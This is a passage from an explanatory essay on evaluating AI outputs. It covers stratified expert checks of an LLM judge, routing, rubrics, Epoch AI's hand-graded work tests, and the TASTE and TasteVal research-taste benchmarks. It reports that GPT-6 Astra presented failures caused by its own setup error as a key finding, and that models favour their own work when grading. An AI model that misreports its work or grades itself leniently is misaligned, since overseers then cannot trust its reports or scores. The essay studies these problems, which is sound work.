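If experts checked only the unsure outputs, they would find a gap of −0.36, and applying that gap to all 1,000 outputs would give an estimate of 0.44 instead of 0.68. The developer has to check some outputs from each group and weight each group's gap by its share of the outputs, which gives 0.8 × (−0.06) + 0.2 × (−0.36) = −0.12.

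A fixed number of checks gives the most precise correction when each group's share is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its gaps. The standard deviations here are about 0.28 and 0.59, so of 100 checks, about 65 should go to the confident group and 35 to the unsure one. This makes an unsure output about twice as likely to be checked as a confident one. The correction is as precise as one from 126 checks chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues saved far more when they chose which images to show people, because the property they were looking for was rare.

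If the developer instead wants the right verdict on each output, for example to build a training set, experts should check the outputs the judge is unsure about, which researchers call routing. The judge makes 96 of its 160 mistakes on the 200 unsure outputs. Sending all 200 to experts would correct all 96, while sending a random 200 would correct about 32. Routing would leave 64 mistakes among the confident verdicts, and the developer wouldn't know how many there were without also checking a random sample of those verdicts.

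Routing works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong and people are more accurate than the judge on the outputs routed to them. Both conditions held in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, where routing raised overall accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gained almost nothing from routing because their annotators, even with help, were only about as accurate as the model on the questions where its confidence was low.

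The developer can test both conditions with a small pilot. People judge some outputs on which the judge is confident and some on which it is unsure, and the developer compares their accuracy with the judge's in each group. Measuring accuracy requires outputs whose correct verdicts are already known, or judgements more careful than the ones being tested.

### Writing the judgement down once

Experts can also save time by writing a rubric, which lists the criteria they look for, often with points for each. An output's score is the points it earns divided by the points available. Writing a good rubric takes an expert longer than judging one output, but less expensive annotators or a model can then apply it to any number of outputs. Each decision they make is narrower than deciding whether the whole output is good.

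Narrow decisions also make the total less sensitive to random errors. If a grader gets 5% of decisions wrong at random, the score on a rubric with 20 equal criteria will typically be off by about five percentage points. A rule that fails an output for missing any criterion would be much harsher, as *LongNovel* found when it required every piece of a summary to pass. But if a model grader misreads a criterion the same way every time, adding up the points doesn't correct the error.

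Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses rubrics to test whether models can do its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that the rubrics use the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and that a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Staff grade the results by hand, which takes more work than scoring an ordinary benchmark.

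Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, at 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they did 65% of the work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

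A rubric's total score can hide a false finding. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A rubric that gave points for running the pilot, tabulating the results and stating a main finding could award full marks for all three. A criterion about checking for setup errors would catch the mistake, but the rubric's writer would have to think of that criterion in advance.

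Some standards are also hard to write down as criteria. Epoch gave the models many examples of its graphic style, but Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The designer could probably see the problem at once, but it would be hard to write rules that catch every cluttered chart and pass every good one. These omissions do more harm when a rubric is used for training, because the model isn't penalised for faults the rubric leaves out, and the outputs that score best may be the ones with the most unlisted faults.

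Rubrics do work for tasks with clear standards. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates charting in its daily work.

### Models that grade their own work

Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Hand grading therefore revealed a large difference that the benchmarks had missed. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

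Models' bias towards their own work makes it risky to replace the human graders with the models being tested. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which 20 models judged AI outputs. More capable models were no less biased, and were sometimes more so, so developers can't assume that the next model will be a fairer judge.

Careful judgements can correct for this bias, but only if the developer measures the gap between the judge's scores and the careful ones separately for each model. Suppose two models both have a true score of 0.70, and one of them, acting as judge, scores its own outputs 0.85 and the other model's 0.75. The average gap across both models is 0.10. Subtracting it from each score gives 0.75 and 0.65, so the judge still appears 0.10 better than the other model. Subtracting each model's own gap, 0.15 and 0.05, gives 0.70 for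 both.

### When experts disagree

All of these methods treat the experts' verdict as the standard. That is reasonable when they judge most computer programs, but experts often disagree about whether a research idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

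Building the test showed how much effort reliable labels can take. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 (comparable to typical language model output) to 5 (comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher). Four researchers judged each set of three, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also reported their confidence.

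At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. But when a researcher reported strong confidence afterwards, the researchers in the other pair agreed 68% of the time. Also requiring the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points raised this to 83%, but left only 19 comparisons. Baig and colleagues used both filters to choose the final 92 pairs of proposals.

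The work took about 90 researcher-hours, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final test. Most of the judgements were too unreliable to use as labels. The 77% is how often other researchers' scores agreed with the labels on these relatively clear pairs, so it doesn't measure experts' accuracy on research proposals in general.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The ten-minute figure is correct and includes both solo reading and discussion, so some of the labels may be closer to hurried judgements than careful ones.

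More time would resolve only some of the disagreements. In the recorded discussions, 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier research, and a longer look could fix those. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and might take an experiment to settle. A further 21% arose because the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, and there may be no fact that would settle these.

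### How well models predicted the experts

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so Fable 5's result is about two standard errors above 50%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average.

There is some evidence that Fable 5's score wasn't just luck. With more reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats. But both tests used the same labels, so they aren't independent.

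The test also shows how much a written rubric can help a model judge. Baig and colleagues gave five models no guidance, the researchers' rubric, or the rubric with examples of researchers' preferences:

| Model | No guidance | Rubric | Rubric and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% |
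| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% |

All five models did better with the rubric, though three of the gains were five points or less. Adding examples helped two and hurt the others. The models' explanations suggest that they often learned shortcuts from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The models also didn't always follow the rubric, which told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied on how well they answered it. Removing the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 of them. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

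Models look much better when they are scored on experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and a separate coding model ran them, both within a fixed budget. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt by a human expert, and 24 experts took part. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as this baseline to reach the same score (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

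The two tests measure different skills. In *TasteVal*, the problem is fixed and the model can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. In *TASTE*, the model has to predict which plan researchers would prefer before anyone has run an experiment. Opus 5.5 was also not among the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested. But *TasteVal* suggests that a model with a low score on *TASTE* isn't necessarily bad at research. Some of the gap may come from labels that reflect ten researchers' priorities. A model could fail to predict those priorities and still choose good experiments.
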